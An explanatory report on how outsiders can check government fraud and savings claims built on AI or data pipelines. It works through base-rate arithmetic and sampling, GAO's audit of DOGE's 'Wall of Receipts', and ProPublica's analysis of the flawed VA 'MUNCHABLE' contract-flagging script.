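# Checking government claims that rest on AI analysis the public cannot audit

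## What an official claim from an AI pipeline is, and four ways to check it

An official claim is a factual statement by a public body. Governments regularly make such claims about their own spending, such as how much benefit fraud an agency found, how much money a reform saved, or which grants broke the rules. Auditors and caseworkers can produce these claims by reading files. Agencies also produce them by running software over millions of records, too many for anyone to read one by one. That software increasingly includes artificial intelligence, both machine-learning models, which pick up patterns from past cases, and language models like those behind ChatGPT.

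The public usually sees only the final result of this work. Benefit and medical records are confidential, and an agency may also withhold its code, its prompts and its rules for deciding which cases count. Even organizations that use such tools have trouble explaining them. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveyed organizations for its *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report* (2026), and a quarter reported using AI or machine learning in their fraud analysis, up from 18% in 2024. Only 6% felt completely confident explaining how the models reach their decisions.

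### One invented claim, stage by stage

Suppose a benefits agency pays $10,000 a year to each of 1,000,000 recipients. It runs an AI model over its records and announces that it found $585 million in fraud. The pipeline is everything between the raw records and that claim. Somebody gathered data, defined fraud, chose a model or wrote a prompt, set a threshold, had staff review the results or skipped the review, and added up the money. An error can enter at any stage, and later stages may not remove it.

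The first thing to check is the data. If the agency matches its benefit recipients against last year's wage records, a woman who lost her job in January will still appear to draw a salary and benefits at once. The labels on past cases can also be wrong. Sterling Thomas is chief scientist at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. He told a congressional committee that a fraud model may need past payments sorted into three groups: accurate, improper without fraud, and fraudulent (Thomas 2025, *Fraud and Improper Payments*). If too many of those labels are wrong, staff will spend more time finding the AI's mistakes than the AI saves them.

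A comparison can mislead even when its data are accurate. The newsletter GovIntegrity argued this about hospices in Los Angeles in *Why Aggressive Fraud Enforcement Keeps Catching the Wrong People* (June 2026). The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the two big US public health insurance programs, compares each provider's billing with regional and national averages. Where many of the neighbors are shell companies billing for imaginary patients, fraud distorts the regional average and an honest hospice looks abnormal. The newsletter cited one owner who had a quality rating of 9 out of 10 and no formal complaint in five years, and who closed after CMS stopped paying him on suspicion of fraud. It gave no count of how many of the 447 hospices that federal agents suspended that spring were honest, so the essay explains how the mistake can happen but not how common it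 is.

Next, somebody has to define "fraud" as a rule a computer can apply. A typical rule flags any case where declared income differs from income on file. It flags lies, typing errors and late filings by employers without distinguishing between them.

Then comes the model, and here the arithmetic surprises most people. Suppose that 1% of recipients really are committing fraud. The model is a good one: it catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 5% of everyone else. (A flag is a mark that puts a case under suspicion. It is not a finding of fraud.)

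| | Recipients | Flagged | At $10,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committing fraud | 10,000 | 9,000 | $90 million |
| Honest | 990,000 | 49,500 | $495 million |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 58,500 | $585 million |

Of the 58,500 people the model flags, 9,000 are committing fraud. The model's precision, the proportion of its flags that are correct, is therefore 15.4%, and the announced total is six and a half times the number of flagged people who are committing fraud. This can happen without anyone lying or making a programming error. There are 99 honest recipients for every dishonest one, so the 5% of honest recipients who are wrongly flagged far outnumber the 90% of dishonest recipients who are correctly flagged. The agency could still truthfully say that its model classifies 95% of recipients correctly.

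The result depends heavily on how common fraud is. If 10% of recipients were cheating, the same model would have a precision of 67%. If 0.1% were, its precision would be below 2%. An outsider who knows only the catch rate and the error rate therefore can't work out how much of the headline figure is real fraud.

People use "false positive rate" to mean two different things, which hides this problem. It can mean the share of honest recipients who get flagged, which is 5% in the example, or the share of flags that fall on honest recipients, which is 85%. GovIntegrity's essay gives a false positive rate of over 90% for banks' older rule-based systems. That can only be the share of flags that fall on honest customers, since no bank blocks nine in ten of its honest customers.

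Most models score each case, and someone chooses the threshold above which a case is flagged. Suppose the agency lowers the threshold, so that the model catches 95% of the fraud but wrongly flags 10% of honest recipients. It now flags 108,500 people, and the headline figure rises to $1.085 billion, but only $5 million of the increase is real fraud. If the agency instead raises the threshold until the model catches only 60% of the fraud and wrongly flags 0.5% of honest recipients, the figure drops to about $110 million, and more than half of it is real. An official who wants a large figure would choose a lower threshold than one who wants a defensible figure, and the choice would not appear in the press release. A language model may have no explicit threshold, but the wording of the prompt has the same effect. "List anyone who may be ineligible" will produce a longer list than "list anyone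 who is clearly ineligible."

Human review, which Thomas calls vital ("human in the loop"), should correct much of this. If reviewers cleared every wrong flag, the agency would announce $90 million. If they cleared only half, it would still announce $337.5 million. Reviewing 58,500 cases at an hour each would occupy about 30 people for a year, so reviewers would be under pressure to skim. A reviewer who relies on the same outdated wage record as the model will also probably make the same mistake.

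Adding up the amounts can also introduce errors. The agency counted each person's full $10,000, though somebody who hid a part-time job may have been entitled to most of it. The same person can appear on two lists and be counted twice. If the agency counted five years of future payments as fraud it had stopped, the total from the same flags would be $2.9 billion.

### Fraud, improper payments and what a dollar figure counts

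US law defines an improper payment as one that was too high, too low, or should not have been made at all. Agencies must also count a payment as improper when missing paperwork prevents them from telling whether it was proper. Fraud means obtaining something of value through willful misrepresentation, and Thomas notes that courts or other adjudicators decide whether an act was fraud.

Fraud and improper payments overlap only partly. Rebecca Shea, a fraud specialist at GAO, gave an example in a podcast, GAO (2026). A reviewer looking for improper payments checks that the document exists and has the right codes and signature. If the signature is missing, the payment counts as improper, even if the patient got the treatment and the bill was correct. If somebody forged the whole document, the payment can pass the review.

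Federal agencies estimated $186 billion of improper payments for fiscal year 2025, according to GAO's *Improper Payments*, published in April 2026. About $153 billion was overpayments, and $10 billion was money people should have received and didn't. Agencies could not classify about $14 billion either way, and $8 billion went to people who were entitled to it, but through a process that broke a rule. An official who called the whole $186 billion "fraud" would be including the $10 billion in underpayments.

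GAO has also estimated fraud itself, at $233 billion to $521 billion a year, using data from 2018 to 2022. That is more than the improper payments for 2025. The fraud estimate can be higher because the methods and years differ, some programs report no improper-payment estimate, and good forgeries pass the paperwork check. Shea put the range at 3 to 7 percent of federal obligations and warned that it cannot be used to show trends.

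Below these national estimates are the figures that agencies attach to particular cases, and they differ by how far a case has got. Suspected fraud is what flags produce; the invented $585 million is nothing more than that. Money charged is the amount that prosecutors allege. Money referred for collection is a debt that an agency has handed to someone else to chase, which the supposed debtor may dispute or never pay. Money recovered is money the government has back. (Savings are a separate matter again, since GAO defines cost savings and cost avoidance separately.)

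One case had several of these totals at once. In June 2025 the US Justice Department announced charges in Operation Gold Rush, an alleged scheme to use stolen identities to bill Medicare, the insurance program for older Americans, for urinary catheters. CMS published the announcement as *National Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in 324 Defendants Charged* (2025). The group allegedly submitted $10.6 billion in claims. Medicare was due to pay about $4.45 billion of that, and officials stopped all but about $41 million. Private insurers that supplement Medicare paid roughly $900 million. Investigators had seized $27.7 million. Anyone could cite a government figure to call the scheme either a $10.6 billion fraud or a $41 million loss to Medicare. The department credited "proactive data analytics" with spotting the billing and did not attribute the detection to AI.

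The headline figure for the whole operation that day, of which Gold Rush was the largest part, was $14.6 billion in "intended loss." The government put actual losses at $2.9 billion, Fortune (2025) reported, and seizures came to $245 million. All of this rested on charges, which the department described as allegations. Court outcomes give firmer numbers. In congressional testimony, the procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman (2026) cited a record $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments for fiscal 2025 under the False Claims Act, the law the government uses to sue those who bill it falsely. That total counts what defendants agreed or were ordered to pay, which may differ from what the government collects.

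### Four ways to check

**Reproducing the run** means putting the same data through the same method and seeing whether the same number comes out. The checker needs nearly everything the agency has: the records as they stood at the time of the run, the code, the exact model version, the prompt, the threshold and the notes of whoever reviewed the flags. With a language model even that may not be enough, because the same prompt can return different answers on different runs. A match would establish that the agency reported its own output honestly and added correctly, but not that the output, such as the invented run's 58,500 flags and $585 million, is true.

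**Recomputing from independent records** means estimating the same quantity without the model, using sources such as payment ledgers, tax files, contract databases or court dockets. The checker needs records that cover the same people and period, but not access to the pipeline. Sometimes a rough upper limit is enough. If the program paid the group in question $300 million in total, the agency can't have found $585 million of fraud in those payments. When the figures don't match, though, the checker can't identify the cause without looking inside the pipeline. The agency's data may be wrong, its definition may be unusual, or the other records may have gaps.

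**Investigate a random sample.** Pick 400 of the 58,500 flagged cases at random and look into each one properly: interview the recipient, get the payslips, call the employer. On average about 62 will prove to be fraud, or 15.5%. The margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of the sample that proved to be fraud and n is the size of the sample. With p = 0.155 and n = 400 this comes to 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. So between 12% and 19% of the flags are right, and the $585 million contains roughly $70 million to $111 million of fraud. The checker has learned this without seeing a line of code. Nor does the size of the pile matter much, since 400 cases would give practically the same margin if the agency had flagged five million people.

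The US government already uses this method for improper payments. The White House budget office requires agencies to have a statistically valid sampling plan for programs at significant risk of such payments (Fairweather 2021, *Transmittal of Appendix C to OMB Circular A-123*). For child care subsidies, a regulation reprinted on CustomsMobile requires each state to review a random sample of case records large enough for a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus 5 percentage points. The formula above, with 1.645 in place of 1.96, gives a sample of about 270 cases in the worst case.

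Sampling does need access to the case files and the power to ask people questions, which outsiders rarely have. It also needs a list of every flagged case, because ten examples that an agency picks for a press conference can't be used to estimate precision. The results can be no better than the investigators' definition of fraud, and where payments vary in size, the sample has to account for dollars as well as cases. Sampling flagged cases also doesn't measure the fraud that the model missed, which in the example is 1,000 people among the 941,500 without a flag. A random sample of 400 from that group would have about a two-in-three chance of containing none of them.

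**A checker can examine the process** by reading the documentation and interviewing staff to learn where the training data came from, who tested the model and on what, and whether reviewers could overrule it. GAO's 2021 framework for AI in government lists 31 practices to look for, including documenting the sources of training data. This check requires cooperative staff and written records, but not necessarily access to the data. It can find a missing safeguard, but it cannot give a corrected total.

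An agency can follow the required procedure for reporting improper payments and still publish a doubtful number. Each year inspectors general, the independent auditors and investigators inside federal agencies, check whether their agencies met the legal requirements. The criteria in a guide from their joint council, CIGIE, include whether the agency published a target for reducing improper payments and whether each program's estimated rate is under 10%. GAO counted 12 of 24 large agencies as fully compliant for fiscal 2024, but two of those 12 still received recommendations from their inspectors general, including on the reliability of the estimates.

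### Who does the checking

A checker's legal power mostly determines which of these methods it can use. GAO can audit across the federal government and reports to Congress. Inspectors general each work inside a single agency, with auditors and law enforcement officers on staff, and a 1978 law makes them responsible for preventing and detecting fraud, waste and abuse. Courts can order an agency to hand over evidence and can decide whether something was fraud, but only in disputes brought to them. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can request federal agency records, subject to nine exemptions.

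Reporters have no special powers, but they can compare a claim with public records and ask officials to back it up. In February 2025, President Donald Trump and Elon Musk said their cost-cutting drive, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), had uncovered billions in fraud and abuse. Amy Sherman and Claire Cranford of the fact-checking site PolitiFact asked the White House for evidence. It sent back a list of canceled contracts and subscriptions, along with GAO's estimate of fraud across the whole government, they reported in *Trump, Musk claim government 'fraud' without showing proof* (2025). Robert Westbrooks, who had run the committee overseeing pandemic spending, reviewed the list and saw no evidence that anyone had intended to deceive.

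## The DOGE savings page: auditors recompute the figures from public records

DOGE's best-known official claim, a running total of the money it had saved, drew on canceled contracts, which the White House also offered PolitiFact as evidence of fraud. Nothing in the record shows that AI calculated this total. The fullest check of it is GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026), which GAO completed in fourteen months without help from DOGE.

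DOGE began on January 20, 2025, the first day of Donald Trump's second term, when he signed an executive order that renamed the US Digital Service, a White House technology unit, the US DOGE Service. The order also created a temporary organization within it, set to end on July 4, 2026. Elon Musk led the effort at first and stepped back after a few months (Freking, 2026, *DOGE seems to have hallucinated government savings*). A second order, in February 2025, directed agencies to review their contracts, grants and property with in-house DOGE teams, which generally had a leader, an engineer, a human resources specialist and an attorney. GAO's *DOGE Information on Personnel and Ethics Activities* (2026) counted 206 DOGE personnel in the Executive Office of the President alone over the first year.

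DOGE opened its savings page, the "Wall of Receipts," on February 17, 2025, with a headline figure of $55 billion. The contracts itemized below it came to a little over $16 billion, according to MPR News' *DOGE released data about federal contract savings. It doesn't add up* (2025). About half of that was a mistake, because DOGE had listed one contract's savings as $8 billion instead of $8 million. Fortune (2025) noted that two days later DOGE had corrected the entry but left the $55 billion figure unchanged.

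By the last update, on January 1, 2026, the headline total had reached $215 billion. Just over half of it, $110.3 billion, came from itemized cuts: $61 billion from contracts, $49.2 billion from grants and $113 million from leases. DOGE attributed the remaining $105 billion or so to categories such as workforce reductions, interest savings and "fraud and improper payment deletion." It published no entries for these categories, and GAO's audit did not cover them. DOGE also understated the itemized share in July 2025, when the total stood at $199 billion. A copy of the page from that month, *Estimated Savings* (2025), put the share at about 30%, but the itemized cuts on the page added up to 49%.

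The temporary organization ended on schedule in July 2026, though NBC Palm Springs (2026) reported that some of its staff still worked at federal agencies. The White House budget office said it would publish no closing report, according to WTOP News' *DOGE won’t get a closing report detailing savings or workforce cuts* (2026). GAO found the savings page still up on July 7, and MeriTalk reported it live on August 6, although some outlets reported that DOGE's website had gone offline. The page is therefore the nearest thing to a final account from DOGE.

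### Matching the entries to federal databases

Democratic senators Gary Peters and Richard Blumenthal asked GAO to evaluate the savings. The auditors compared DOGE's entries with three sets of official records. The first was the Federal Procurement Data System (FPDS), to which agencies must report their contract actions. The second was USAspending.gov, a public website that also covers grants. For leases, the auditors used an internal tracker at the General Services Administration (GSA), which rents office space for other agencies.

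An auditor needs a contract's number to look it up. DOGE listed 13,476 contracts, and GAO found that 3,751 of them, or 27.8%, had no identifying information. These included all 3,506 contracts from the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which has since become part of the State Department.

DOGE originally published the USAID details but removed them by the end of March 2025, after GAO had downloaded a copy. The auditors identified 1,864 of the USAID contracts by matching the old entries to the new ones on termination date, savings and contract value. They found another 31, at the Department of Defense, by searching for the wording of DOGE's descriptions. That left 1,856 contracts, with $7.2 billion in claimed savings, that outsiders could not trace. DOGE kept no public archive of its changes, so auditors who started work in April 2025 could not have looked up any USAID contract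 from the page.

DOGE reported every contract on the list as terminated. When the auditors checked FPDS in April 2026, contracts with a full or partial termination accounted for only 43.2% of the claimed savings. Another 2,503 contracts, with $27.4 billion in claimed savings, had no termination action. The agencies may have cut some of these contracts back in other ways, such as by lowering the maximum they could spend.

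FPDS also has gaps. It does not separate full terminations from partial ones, and terminated defense contracts can take 90 days to appear in it. State Department officials told GAO that nobody had updated the records of several thousand contracts after the staff cuts at USAID, so some USAID contracts that look active in FPDS have ended. The auditors found that unterminated contracts at other agencies alone accounted for 39% of all the contract savings DOGE claimed.

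Government auditing standards, which GAO writes, require auditors to have "sufficient, appropriate evidence" for their findings and to assess computer-processed data before relying on it, even if they extracted the data themselves. GAO tested all of its sources for missing data, duplicate entries and invalid values, and interviewed the GSA officials responsible for FPDS and the lease tracker. It concluded that the federal data was reliable enough to give insight into how DOGE had made its estimates. That does not necessarily mean the data was reliable enough to establish how much the government saved, and GAO did not offer a corrected total for contracts or grants.

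### Testing DOGE's formula

DOGE's savings page defined a contract's total value as "the potential expenditure including options" and the saving as that value minus the amount currently obligated. An obligation is money that an agency has legally committed to a contractor. An option is extra work or time that the agency may choose to buy later.

Both quantities are in FPDS, so the auditors could run the formula on the 11,620 contracts they had identified. When the result did not match DOGE's figure, they tried two other calculations, based on reductions in the contract's value and on deobligations (releases of money already committed).

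| How DOGE reached its figure | Contracts | Claimed savings | Share of savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated formula | 7,710 | $16.8 billion | 27.5% |
| A deobligation or a cut in contract value | 1,431 | $12.7 billion | 21% |
| No method GAO could identify | 2,479 | $24.3 billion | 40% |
| Contract not traceable | 1,856 | $7.2 billion | 11.8% |

The stated formula fits most of the contracts, but most of the claimed savings come from contracts it doesn't fit. Someone who tried it on a handful of randomly chosen entries might well have concluded that DOGE's method was sound.

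Even where the formula fits, it usually doesn't measure savings. Suppose an agency buys a year of IT support for $2 million, with the option of four more years at the same annual price. The contract's ceiling, or total value, is $10 million, and the agency has obligated $2 million. If the agency cancels after nine months, DOGE's formula gives a saving of $8 million.

The agency had not committed any of that $8 million. If it would have bought only one more year, canceling saves $2 million. If it then pays another firm $2 million to do the same work, canceling saves nothing. The contractor may also claim settlement costs for winding the job up, say $200,000, which the formula does not include.

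The formula also leaves out money that the agency does get back. If the contractor had earned only $1.5 million before the cancellation, the agency can release the remaining $500,000 and use it for something else. The $8 million does not include that $500,000, because the formula subtracts everything obligated.

GAO distinguishes cost savings from cost avoidance. Cost savings are financial benefits from actions that reduce federal costs or put federal money to better use, and in contracting the usual example is a deobligation. Cost avoidance covers steps such as lowering a contract's ceiling or declining an option, which may prevent future spending but don't free up money now. The benefit disappears if the agency later raises the ceiling or awards another contract for the same work. In the example, the $500,000 minus settlement costs counts as savings, and the rest is at most cost avoidance.

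Reporters had already found single entries that greatly overstated savings. DOGE claimed nearly $3 billion from canceling a contract for an empty shelter for migrant children. The government had committed to spending no more than $428 million on it through that November, when officials would decide whether to renew. Politico put the real saving at $126 million at most, about 4% of the claim, according to Futurism's *In the DOGEhouse*. CBS News reporters examined three of the largest cuts DOGE had claimed by the summer of 2025 and concluded that the savings were under 3% of the stated amounts (*DOGE continues to say it's cutting costs*).

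### Twenty-one contracts in detail

Databases can't show why an agency changed a contract or what it did next, so GAO also picked 31 contracts from the three agencies with the largest claimed savings: USAID, the Department of Defense and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). It asked for the contract files and questioned the officials who managed the contracts. USAID never responded, which left 21 contracts. DOGE had claimed $7.5 billion in savings on these, and the auditors found $77.8 million in deobligations, about 1% of the claim.

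According to the audit's appendix, $50.2 million of the $77.8 million came from a COVID-19 testing contract for which DOGE had claimed no savings. On the contracts where DOGE did claim savings, agencies released only about $27.6 million and later put roughly $9.5 million back into them.

Four defense contracts made up $7.3 billion of the $7.5 billion, and the Pentagon released no money from any of them. For the largest, DOGE claimed $4 billion in savings on an Air Force program to modernize computer networks at more than 187 sites over ten years. The Air Force had lowered the program's spending ceiling by $3.75 billion, from $12.5 billion, and its contracting officials could not explain the other $250 million. An official who helped plan the program said the Air Force could raise the ceiling again if spending approached it, and would probably get approval because the need was critical.

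The second largest entry was a Defense Health Agency contract for IT support at more than 700 military medical facilities, with claimed savings of more than $1.7 billion. DOGE had marked the contract for termination but agreed to leave it alone after Defense officials met with DOGE staff and explained the work. The auditors checked the contract file and FPDS and found that the agency had not ended the contract, reduced its scope or value, or released any funds. DOGE left the entry on its page even though the saving was zero.

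Some agencies did make cuts and then bought the work again. DOGE claimed $28.4 million in savings on a contract to modernize financial management at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. The Air Force, which managed the contract, cut its value by that amount. It then extended the contract by six months and gave the same contractor a new $27.4 million contract, without competition, to finish the same work. A senior Air Force contracting official told the auditors that this approach can raise costs, for example through higher labor rates.

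DOGE claimed $14.7 million in savings on an HHS contract to develop a public health reporting registry. The contract ran to its end, and HHS released the $141,489 that the contractor had not earned.

These results apply only to the contracts GAO examined. The auditors sampled at random, but only from entries with no claimed savings or with claimed savings in the top 10%, at a few chosen offices. The 1% from these 21 contracts therefore can't be applied to the whole $61 billion to conclude that DOGE saved about $600 million on contracts. But most of the sample came from the largest claims, so it does show that the entries that matter most to the total were often the weakest.

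### Grants and leases

The auditors could check much less of DOGE's grant list, which claimed $49.2 billion in savings from 15,887 grants. Entries that GAO could not find on USAspending.gov accounted for 52% of the claimed savings. DOGE was inconsistent about which links it left out. It had removed every contract number for USAID, yet it supplied links for about 94% of the savings it claimed on USAID grants. For HHS grants, it left out links for about 98% of the claimed savings.

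DOGE's stated formula cannot be tested on grants because USAspending.gov does not give a grant's total value. The auditors tried three other formulas, which combined the total funding, the amount obligated and the amount already paid out in different ways. These formulas matched DOGE's figures for 2,334 grants, which account for 4% of the claimed savings. For the remaining 96%, or $47.3 billion, the auditors could not tell how DOGE had calculated the savings or what they consisted of.

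MeriTalk applied the 96% figure to all the savings DOGE claimed, but it covers only grants. It also doesn't mean that 96% of the grant savings are false. GAO wrote that it could not tell from these data whether DOGE's figures were too high or too low. Grant files might have answered the question, but USAID did not supply its files, and a technical fault delayed those from HHS until June 2026, too late for a full analysis. GAO's preliminary look at the HHS files suggested that they would not have changed the finding.

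Combining the two categories, the auditors found some formula that gave DOGE's number for about $31 billion of the $110 billion.

Leases went quite differently, because GSA cooperated and its tracker had the rent and the end date of each lease. GSA's method is to multiply the days left on a lease by the daily rent, and the auditors confirmed that DOGE had used it for most of the entries. They could then go through all 264 leases and find the errors:

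- DOGE gave a total of $113 million, but its own entries added up to $53.5 million. GAO never got an explanation.
- GSA had already been ending 108 of the 264 leases before DOGE existed. They accounted for $15.3 million.
- For 44 other leases, agencies had withdrawn the termination and kept the space.

After these and some smaller corrections, GAO put the savings at $31.8 million, less than a third of what DOGE had claimed. That amount leaves out moving costs, early termination fees, and the cost of reversing a decision. In one case, an agency wanted to keep its space after GSA had given notice, but the building's owner refused to let GSA withdraw it. GSA had to negotiate a new lease with a five-year commitment that cost over $1.5 million a year more.

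Leases, which make up about 0.1% of the itemized savings, are the only category in which the auditors could replace DOGE's total with a better one.

### What GAO could not find out

GAO asked DOGE for a meeting and sent it written questions, but DOGE did not respond to either. A response might have explained how DOGE arrived at the $24.3 billion in contract savings for which the auditors found no method, or why the total for leases was double the sum of its parts.

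On paper, GAO has strong powers to get such answers. Federal law (31 U.S.C. § 716) gives it a right to agency records. If an agency does not produce them within a reasonable time, the head of GAO can send a written demand, which the agency must answer within 20 days. GAO can then report a refusal to the president and Congress, and after another 20 days it can sue. The president or the White House budget director can block the suit by certifying that certain FOIA exemptions would cover the records and that disclosure could substantially impair the government's operations.

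Suing the White House is hard in practice. In 2002 GAO sued Vice President Dick Cheney for records of his energy task force. A judge dismissed the case for lack of standing, without deciding whether GAO had a right to the records, and GAO did not appeal. Congress reaffirmed GAO's right to sue in 2017. The audit of the savings page describes GAO's unanswered requests but mentions no formal demand or lawsuit.

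Before the audit came out, White House spokesman Harrison Fields had defended the figures in response to the shelter story. "All numbers are rigorously scrubbed with agency procurement officials," he told Politico in the statement that Futurism quoted, adding that DOGE updated them in real time. DOGE also warned on the page that its figures might not match the federal databases because they came directly from agency officials. This is a reasonable explanation for some of the mismatches, especially where FPDS was out of date. But the auditors also consulted agency officials, and those at the Air Force could not account for the number. Defense Health Agency officials had told DOGE that the contract should continue, and DOGE had agreed.

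GAO's report does not mention AI. DOGE staff did use AI tools in choosing what to cut, including one that reviewed contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs and ChatGPT for reviewing humanities grants. But GAO checked the amounts DOGE attached to its cuts, not how DOGE selected them, so its findings are not evidence for or against those tools. The headline on Freking's article uses "hallucinated," the usual word for a language model's inventions, but nothing in the article suggests that a model produced the savings figures.

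GAO recommended only that the Executive Office of the President, through the US DOGE Service, prominently display the data's known problems and limitations on the page. DOGE already noted there that the list was a subset of its cuts and gave the date of the last update, but it did not disclose that it had often departed from its own formula or that it had left out the costs of ending contracts, grants and leases. GAO did not ask it to correct or remove any entry, including the $1.7 billion for the contract that DOGE had agreed to keep. Federal agencies are free to ignore GAO's recommendations. FedScoop's *DOGE ‘Wall of Receipts’ padded figures, included baseless claims* reported that GAO listed this one as open when the audit came out, and that the White House did not respond when a reporter asked whether it would comply.

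## The Veterans Affairs contract tool: what its published code showed

GAO's audit did not cover how DOGE chose what to cut, but outsiders got to see part of that process at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The VA runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics, and it pays private companies for much of what they need. In February 2025, Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The VA counted 76,000 contracts of its own. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer DOGE sent to the VA, put the number at 90,000 and thought nobody could read them all in time.

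Lavingia wrote a script that fed contracts to a language model and had it mark the ones the VA could do without as "MUNCHABLE." The model marked more than 2,000. The nonprofit newsroom ProPublica reported this on June 6, 2025, and published an annotated reading of the prompt with the story. Lavingia had nearly 15 years' experience as a programmer and entrepreneur, but no formal training in AI and no background in health care or government. He started on March 17 and had a first version running the next day, with an AI system writing some of the code.

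### Two passes over the first few pages

The script sent each document to the model twice, first to extract the contract number, total value and other details, and then to decide whether the contract was munchable and give a reason. Lavingia used the same system prompt, the text that sets a model's general behavior, both times. The prompt covered munchable status, "soft services" and diversity programs, which don't help a model extract a contract number. Experts told ProPublica that irrelevant instructions can confuse a model.

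In both passes, the model received only the first 10,000 characters of the document, about 2,500 words. It would have assessed a 25,000-word contract on a tenth of the text, and the opening pages of these contracts held only sparse summary information. The limit puzzled the experts because OpenAI's models accept inputs more than 50 times as long. Lavingia replied that he had to use an older OpenAI model that the VA already had under contract. That explains a limit on length, but even a model with a short limit can process a long document in pieces.

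The judgment pass sorted contracts by their distance from the patient. Level 0 was "direct patient care," such as bedside nurses, which the model was supposed to spare. Level 1 covered consultants whom the VA could not replace with its own staff. The model was supposed to mark diversity programs and contracts "multiple layers removed" from veterans' care for cutting. Lavingia also listed jobs that he thought VA employees could easily take over and asked the model to consider whether prices were reasonable. He did not define "core medical/benefits" or "necessary consultant," and gave the model no information about normal prices.

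One list in the prompt starts at number 2. Lavingia guessed that a DOGE colleague had found an earlier version not aggressive enough and suggested changes, and that he had disagreed with the first suggestion. ProPublica noticed that every correction in the prompt dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag, rather than contracts it had flagged wrongly. Correcting only for missed contracts has the same effect as lowering the threshold of a fraud model.

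### Tying an error to a line

Lavingia had put a version of the script on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in late March 2025. He wrote on his blog that Musk had asked a room of people about improving DOGE's public image, and that Musk said yes when Lavingia asked to publish his code. Anyone could therefore read the prompt without filing a FOIA request, but ProPublica got the output from a source. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool 'Munching' Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* describes how the source approached the reporter Vernal Coleman with internal VA documents, including a memo on automating the choice of contracts. The source later supplied the code on an SD card, along with results from early runs and the contracts the model had flagged.

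The reporters could identify specific errors because they had the tool's results. They could take a flagged contract, read the model's reason, look for the matching words in the prompt, and find out what the contract was for from public contracting sites and people who worked with it. Someone with only the GitHub version could have predicted that a model would make mistakes judging contracts from their first few pages, but couldn't have named a contract it misjudged. The reporters also had half a dozen specialists in AI and government procurement examine the material, and all of them called the script flawed.

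In the simplest case, internet service for VA offices, the model's reasons were that the service was "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care" and that staff could probably do the work in-house. Both ideas come from the prompt. Lavingia had given the model no category for things that hospitals need but patients never see.

The model also flagged many audit and compliance contracts as "soft services." In one case it flagged a contract even though its own explanation described the work as "essential to ensuring accurate medical records and billing." Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, pointed out that Lavingia had asked the model to distinguish two types of service without stating which type to keep.

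More than 500 contracts were on the list because of the passage on work that the VA could easily do itself. Cary Coglianese, who studies government use of AI at the University of Pennsylvania, said that it is cheaper to contract for services like these. The VA also had a hiring freeze at the time, and officials wanted to cut about 80,000 jobs. Lavingia agreed that outside firms might be better able to do some of the work.

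The worst case was a contract for which the extraction pass returned "not found" in every field. The model wrote that, "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services," the contract met the criteria, and flagged it. The contract covered maintenance of ceiling lifts, the hoists that staff use to move patients, at VA medical centers including three sites in Maryland. Its text described the lifts as "critical safety devices for employees and patients." This was a factual error, regardless of anyone's opinion of what the VA needs. One more line of code, sending any contract with empty fields to a person, would have prevented it.

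The link between the code and the tool's errors is very strong for the 10,000-character cutoff, because the limit is in the code and the model could not have used text it never received. The link is weaker for the wording of the prompt. The reporters relied on the reasons the model gave, nearly all of which contained some form of "direct patient care," but a language model's stated reason is more output from the same model and may not describe what produced the answer. The direct test would be to change one line, run the same contracts again and count the flags. ProPublica's articles do not describe such a test.

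The published mistakes don't show the tool's precision, the share of its flags that were correct. The reporters looked for mistakes and published striking ones, which helps show how the tool failed but not how often. Even a random sample of the 2,000 flagged contracts would have been hard to score. An investigator can settle whether a benefit recipient committed fraud, at least in principle, but "munchable" had no definition to check a flag against, and two experienced VA managers could have disagreed about the same contract.

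### What a public database would have caught

The model wrongly valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Those valuations would add up to about $37.4 billion.

These mistakes began with Lavingia's instruction to extract the "total contract value" from the document. Some documents were outdated and listed misleadingly large amounts. Others contained several dollar figures, and the model picked an irrelevant one. The right numbers were already on USAspending.gov, the public site that GAO's auditors used to check DOGE's savings. Waldo Jaquith, who oversaw technology contracting at the Treasury Department, called reading them out of the documents "the lazy approach." Lavingia acknowledged the errors and said VA staff later corrected them, but it is unclear how many they caught.

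An outsider with the flagged list but not the code could have found the wrong values by looking up the contract numbers. Sorting the list by value would have been easier, since it shows 1,100 different contracts at the same price.

The database is much less useful for checking the model's judgments. It can show that the VA pays a company to service ceiling lifts, but judging whether a ward can manage without the lifts requires reading the contract and asking the nurses.

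### From flag to cancellation

Lavingia told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." He said he gave VA employees a list with the "munchable" contracts at the top, and that no contract ended without human review. VA press secretary Pete Kasperowicz also said that employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, reviewed contracts several times before any cut. In the statement ProPublica quoted, he praised DOGE's vetting and said the department was happy to set "this commonsense precedent," but he did not address the tool's errors.

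The best-known VA cancellations can't have come from the tool, because Lavingia wrote its first version about two weeks after the department announced them. In early March 2025, the Department of Veterans Affairs' *VA to terminate 585 non-mission-critical or duplicative contracts* (2025) announced cuts to contracts worth about $1.8 billion, of which the department expected to free about $900 million.

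ProPublica compared the list of flagged contracts with public records and found that the VA had canceled at least two dozen of them by June. One was for maintaining a gene sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments. Another paid for blood sample analysis by Columbia University, and a third helped the VA measure and improve nursing care.

Those matches show that some contracts were both flagged and canceled, but not that the flags led to the cancellations. Democratic staff on the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee counted 655 canceled contracts by the end of May. If the VA had chosen 655 of its 76,000 contracts at random, about 17 would have been among 2,000 flagged ones. "At least two dozen" is a minimum, so the true overlap may have been far above chance. The comparison is also crude because nobody has published how many contracts Lavingia ran through the script. A checker would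 need the reviewers' notes and the date of each decision to find out whether the flags influenced the cancellations. The VA declined to give details of its cancellations.

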